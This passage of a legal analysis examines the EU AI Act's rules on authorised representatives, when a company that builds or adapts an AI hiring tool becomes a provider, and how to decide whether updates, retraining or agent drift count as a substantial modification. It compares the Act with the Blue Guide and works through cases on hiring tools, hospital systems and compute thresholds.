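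Article 74 does not close this gap. It provides that references to a "product" in the regulation include AI systems, but it does not mention Article 4, which covers only listed products. Nannini and colleagues are right about AI inside a listed product. For example, a Chinese manufacturer of talking toys does need a responsible person, but that is because toy law applies.

Under the AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before making a high-risk system available, as the European Commission's *Article 22* page shows. In the Guide's general model, appointing one is optional. An importer is enough under Article 4, but under the AI Act it cannot take the representative's place unless it also holds a mandate.

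The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation and carried out the conformity assessment, and keeps these records available for ten years. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and inform the authority. According to Friedl (2025), a provider that fails to appoint a representative risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and representatives can also be fined.

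Recital 82, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, helps explain the stricter rule. It refers to the different ways of supplying digital products and calls for a person in the EU who can inform the authorities "under all circumstances". A firm that sells a hosted tool directly from Oregon has no importer, so without a representative the authorities would have nobody in the EU to contact.

The disagreement matters most for systems that are not high-risk. Suppose a Canadian company sells a customer-service chatbot to shops in the EU. If Nannini and colleagues are right, the company needs a responsible person now. The better reading is that it doesn't, because Article 22 covers only high-risk systems and a recital cannot extend it to others.

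### A CV-ranking tool built on a chat system

In CERRE's paper, Schnurr applies Article 25 to a recruitment tool. A developer sells a general-purpose chat system that is not high-risk. A second company licenses it and builds a tool that sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt. The tool returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that the second company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even though it has not changed the chat system technically, because it has given the system a new purpose and filtering job applications is a listed high-risk use.

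This conclusion is sound, although the company may be a provider even without Article 25. It has developed a new system from a bought-in part, so it meets the definition in Article 3(3) if it markets the tool or uses it under its own name. The Guide's rule on assembled products supports this reading of Article 3(3).

The chat system developer's duties depend on which route applies. Under Article 25(1)(c), the developer is the original provider and can avoid the duty to help by clearly ruling out high-risk uses. If Article 3(3) alone applies, the developer is a supplier under Article 25(4), which has no such exception. The company building the tool should get a written agreement on documentation and testing before it starts building. If the developer refuses, the company will struggle to show how the tool meets the Act's requirements and may have to choose another chat system. If the company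 uses the tool on its own applicants, it also has a deployer's duties.

### HR staff with a general assistant

In the harder case, a company licenses the chat system as a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some have it systematically compare candidates by skills, experience and degrees. CERRE leaves open whether the company becomes a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members, including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because a provider's duties include a full conformity assessment.

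Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act applies to those who "modify the intended purpose" of a system, which suggests a decision by the company, not just a habit among its staff. If one recruiter pastes a CV into the assistant, the company has hardly given the assistant a new purpose. The case is different if management issues a standard prompt for comparing applicants and tells recruiters to use it.

Whether a system is high-risk also depends on its task. Under Article 6(3), a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception never applies to profiling, which is the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics. A plain summary that a recruiter reads alongside the CV is probably preparatory, but a systematic comparison of candidates comes much closer to evaluating them and probably counts as profiling.

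A company that wants to remain a deployer should therefore tell its HR staff in writing that they may not use the assistant to compare, score or rank applicants, and check that they comply. It should also find out whether the vendor advertises the assistant for recruitment, because if it does, the company could have a deployer's duties under Article 26 even though it has changed nothing.

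## Deciding whether a change to an AI system is a substantial modification

After a hiring tool enters the market, its provider fixes bugs, retrains the model and adds features, and its customers adjust the settings. Most of these changes have no legal effect. But a substantial modification turns the tool into a new product that needs a new conformity assessment, and a customer who makes one takes over the provider's duties under Article 25.

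### The Guide's test for software

In section 2.1 of the Guide, the European Commission compares ordinary software updates to maintenance. An update substantially modifies a product only if all three of these conditions hold:

- **Unforeseen change:** the update alters the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
- **Risk:** the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen, because of the update.
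- **Supply:** someone makes the product available or, if the law in question covers it, puts it into service.

Under the Blue Guide, a repair can improve a product's performance without making it a new product. For example, if a repairer fits a kettle with a heating element that performs better thanks to technical progress, the kettle does not count as new as long as it stays within the use and range of performance its designer intended.

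If all three conditions are met, whoever made the change becomes the manufacturer. That person must assess the product against the current rules, update the technical documentation, sign a new declaration of conformity and put their own name and address on the product. They do not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, but they must show why the old results are still valid.

Under the Guide, an update counts as maintenance only if it cannot affect the product's compliance. An update that might affect compliance without raising the risk is therefore neither maintenance nor a substantial modification, and the Guide does not explain how to treat it.

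### The AI Act's definition

Under Article 3(23), a change made to an AI system after it has been placed on the market or put into service is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The 2026 amendment seems not to have changed this definition, since none of the eleven changes to the Act listed on the independent information site euaiact.com concerns it.

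"Affected" could mean that the system no longer complies, or only that the old assessment no longer proves that it does. The second meaning is more plausible, because a new assessment is meant to find out whether the system complies. Recital 128 supports this reading by referring to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

Not every change of this kind is substantial. Where a notified body has certified a system under Annex VII, point 4.7 requires that body to examine any change that could affect compliance, and it may decide that a supplement to the certificate is enough. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems under Annex VI, so they must decide for themselves whether a change is substantial. If it is, they also carry out the new conformity assessment internally.

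The clumsy sentence structure of Article 3(23) makes it unclear whether "not foreseen" also applies to changes of purpose. CERRE thinks it does, but Recital 128 calls for a new assessment whenever the intended purpose changes and does not mention foresight at that point. The difference would matter if a vendor wrote in its assessment that it planned to extend its hiring tool to promotions, but tested the tool only on job applicants.

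The vendor should not be able to avoid a new assessment merely by announcing a purpose, because a purpose that was only announced is not one "for which the AI system has been assessed". If the vendor had also tested the tool for promotions, they would already be part of the assessed purpose, and that purpose would not have changed. The two readings therefore lead to the same result as long as "foreseen" means examined rather than just mentioned.

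| | Guide, section 2.1 | AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Initial risk assessment | Initial conformity assessment |
| What must change | Functions, type or performance | Compliance with Articles 8 to 15, or the intended purpose |
| Higher risk or new hazard | Required | Not required |
| New supply or putting into service | Required | Not required |
| Result | New product, full assessment, old tests reusable where unaffected | New system, new conformity assessment; no express rule on old tests |

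The Act does not expressly allow a provider to reuse old test results, but nothing in Annex VI prevents it. The Guide's rule is a sensible way to fill this gap.

### A case in which the tests give different answers

Suppose a vendor adapts its applicant-ranking tool to allocate tasks among a shop's existing staff according to their past behaviour, which Annex III lists as a separate high-risk use. After a poor result, an employee now loses a convenient shift, whereas before an applicant could lose the job. If the hazard is still unfair treatment at work and the risk has fallen, the tool is not a new product under the Guide because the risk condition is not met, but it is a new system under the Act because the vendor has changed the purpose for which it assessed the tool.

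The Guide and the AI Act can also lead to different answers when nobody supplies the product again. If a retailer rewrites part of its own copy of a hiring tool and keeps using it, it is doubtful whether the Guide's supply condition is met, because the Guide generally leaves end-users outside product law. But Article 43(4), in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, requires a new assessment even if the modified system "continues to be used by the current deployer".

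A change should rarely create a new product under the Guide without also being a substantial modification under the Act. Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to identify and manage a system's risks, so a change that unexpectedly raises the risk will nearly always affect compliance. A provider may use the Guide's test as a first check, but a change that does not create a new product under the Guide may still be a substantial modification under the Act.

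The 2026 amendment moved manufacturers of AI-controlled machines to the machinery regulation, which from January 2027 has its own definition of substantial modification. CERRE describes that definition as similar to the Guide's, so for these manufacturers, whether a change has increased the risk is a question of binding law.

### Changes planned in advance

Since the definition covers only unforeseen changes, a provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires the documentation to describe in detail these changes and the technical solutions that keep the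 system compliant.

Recital 128 covers AI systems that continue to learn after release, meaning that they automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A hiring tool that engineers retrain every quarter does not fit this description. Its vendor can rely on Article 3(23), under which changes foreseen in the initial conformity assessment are not substantial modifications, whatever the kind of AI system. The vendor should still document the planned retraining to the standard of Annex IV, because it may have to prove that the assessment covered it.

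A usable plan might have the vendor retrain the same model every three months on recent applications and test each version on a fixed set of CVs. The vendor would release a version only if its accuracy stayed above a stated level and the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates below, say, three percentage points. As CERRE notes, changes beyond the limits of the original risk assessment could create new risks, so the exemption should not cover them.

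The plan also determines who pays for later assessments. A vendor that tests its tool for many roles and settings at the outset spends more, but its customers can adapt the tool without becoming providers. A narrower plan saves the vendor money, but customers who adapt the tool risk becoming providers and paying for a new assessment themselves. Customers should therefore ask to see the plan before they buy.

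### A retailer's hiring tool

CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined competency profile. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data that the model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends who would fit the job.

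CERRE considers the retailer's change likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. Both parts of the definition support this, because the purpose has changed and the old tests did not cover the new data or the videos. The retailer would become the provider. It should also check that the video feature does not infer emotions, since Article 5 generally prohibits this and a conformity assessment cannot lift the ban.

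CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether they are substantial.

**More job roles.** The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies, including accounting jobs. The definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", so ranking accountants falls outside a purpose limited to entry-level shop jobs. However, Article 3(23) requires a change to the AI system, and the retailer has changed only how it uses the system. It probably has not made a substantial modification, but it is breaching its Article 26 duty to follow the vendor's instructions. If the vendor itself extends the purpose to all roles, the system probably needs a new assessment under recital 128.

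Suppose a retailer's HR department routinely retrains a vendor's hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, and the model's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor's plan covers retraining and the results stay within its limits, this is not a substantial modification. Without a plan, the answer depends on the size of the shift. The retailer cannot show that it is still only a deployer unless it tests the retrained model.

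**New scoring weights.** The retailer changes the weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor provided. The vendor evidently foresaw such changes, so they are probably not a substantial modification. This argument is weaker if the vendor tested only the default settings. An untested setting, such as a much higher weight for uninterrupted employment, could disadvantage women who have taken parental leave. The vendor should therefore block settings it has not tested.

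**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. Of the four changes, this is the most likely to be a substantial modification, even if accuracy improves, because the old results on bias, robustness and human oversight describe a different model. Under the Guide, a change that only lowered the risk would not create a new product, but the Act has no such exception. A vendor could plan for the replacement by setting tests that any new model must pass, although it cannot have assessed a model that did not yet exist. It should also make sure its supplier cannot switch versions without notice.

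### One hospital system's update degrades another

The definition looks at one system at a time, and CERRE's hospital case shows where that falls short. A hospital links four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- a risk score that estimates a patient's chance of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery
- an anaesthesia adviser that suggests drug doses and is more cautious with patients whose risk score is high
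- a ward alarm that warns of deterioration, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to reduce needless alarms
- a bed planner that uses the ward alarm's estimates

The vendor of the risk score recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan declared in advance covers the update, so the risk score has probably not undergone a substantial modification. But the update slightly changes what the scores mean, which can make the ward alarm worse even though nobody has modified the alarm. An 80-year-old who used to count as high-risk may now count as low-risk, and the alarm will then wait longer before it alerts a nurse.

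The ward alarm does not fit the definition either, since nobody has changed it. The Guide suggests a possible solution, because in some cases it treats a combination of products put together by the same person as a single finished product, for which that person is responsible. The hospital would then be the provider of a combined system, and the recalibration would be a change to that system. But these are four separate products with separate purposes, and a court might well hesitate to treat a hospital as a provider just because it connected them.

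The Act's monitoring duties fit this case better. Article 72 requires a provider to monitor its system after sale, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems, and Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the systems it uses. In practice, the vendor of the risk score should announce the recalibration, and the hospital should test the ward alarm with the new scores on past patients' data before switching to them.

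### The threshold for general-purpose models

General-purpose models do not undergo a conformity assessment, so Article 3(23) provides no baseline for judging changes to them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines instead use the test of whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the compute used to train the original model.

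A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training data. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Threshold: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- Retraining on one billion tokens of a company's own documents: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

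The company uses one five-thousandth of the threshold amount of compute, so it does not become a model provider. It would need to retrain the model on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the company cannot find or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. Even the lower threshold is about eighty times what the company uses.

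The threshold still appears to apply. It is not among the changes listed for July 2026 on euaiact.com, and CERRE treated the underlying rule as current in June. But the Commission could revise the threshold without amending the Act, because it appears only in guidelines.

The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor measure of the change's effect. For example, a short round of retraining can remove a model's safeguards. Staying below the threshold also doesn't rule out a substantial modification when the retrained model runs inside a high-risk system. If the company in this example built its model into a hiring tool already on the market, the retraining could be a substantial modification of the tool, however little compute it took.

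### Systems that change continuously

Both tests compare a product before and after a change, which assumes that the change happens at an identifiable point. Nannini and colleagues object that the Guide's test was made for firmware updates and separate software patches, and fits poorly with AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email and databases. An agent may build up a memory over months or find new ways to combine its tools. Its behaviour can then change without a single update to assess or anyone supplying the product again. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

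The objection is stronger against the Guide than against the Act, because the Act does not require a new supply. Nannini and colleagues accept that much of what agents do raises no problem. Choosing a tool from a documented list, or looking up documents to answer a question, is not a modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. Learning that changes the model's parameters after release may be a modification if the assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is behaviour that nobody planned, such as an agent combining tools to do work outside its documented uses.

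For such systems, they propose saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, monitoring its behaviour against the assessed baseline, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour drifts too far from that baseline. The law can then be applied to a series of comparisons rather than to a continuous process. They conclude that providers cannot lawfully market high-risk agents whose drift is untraceable, and they describe this as the current legal position. However, the argument will apply to listed uses such as hiring only from December 2027.

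The choice of baseline matters just as much for ordinary updates. Suppose a hiring tool's monthly updates each widen the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates by half a percentage point. A vendor that compares each version only with the previous one will never see an increase of more than half a point, but after a year the gap will have grown by six points. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra burden. The definition arguably already requires counting changes cumulatively, because it measures them against the initial conformity assessment.

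Planning changes in advance does not solve the whole problem. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, calls it "practically untenable" to anticipate and analyse every permissible change, especially in generative systems. His example is a tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes through an interface, outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains stable, but clinicians notice a change in which patients receive explanations that are useless in conversations with their families.

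A plan can set limits on results instead of listing every change, as in the example of quarterly retraining, so Ferrario's objection is partly overstated. But limits work only for qualities the provider thought to measure. A plan that tracked only accuracy would have missed the useless explanations, and the provider's plan would not have covered the engineers' changes at all. Planning changes in advance therefore works well for scheduled retraining but poorly for unexpected behaviour.

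Ferrario proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one overall level of trustworthiness, and reassessing a system when it drops to a lower level. Under this approach, a temporary decline in one quality could be acceptable if the others stayed high. The overall level could work as a warning signal, but it cannot replace the legal test, because a high-risk system must meet each of the Act's requirements. For example, speed and accuracy in a hiring tool cannot make up for biased training data.

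### Guidelines still to come

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December. CERRE recommends that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as the EU's guidance on medical device software does.

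The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected hardware and software, offers the best available hint of the Commission's approach. Its definition of substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's. A change counts if it affects compliance with the essential requirements or modifies the intended purpose. According to CERRE, the Commission's draft guidance on that law distinguishes routine software updates from substantial ones by whether they introduce new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new attack routes or scenarios and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks.

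The Commission has thus read the Guide's risk condition into a definition that does not contain it. If it did the same for the AI Act, a vendor that replaced the model in its hiring tool with one that was better in every respect might not need a new assessment. The case for doing so is weaker under the AI Act, because changing the model can affect fairness and human oversight in ways that a security analysis would not reveal. A vendor could cite the cybersecurity guidance to support a narrow reading, but that guidance is non-binding and concerns a different law.
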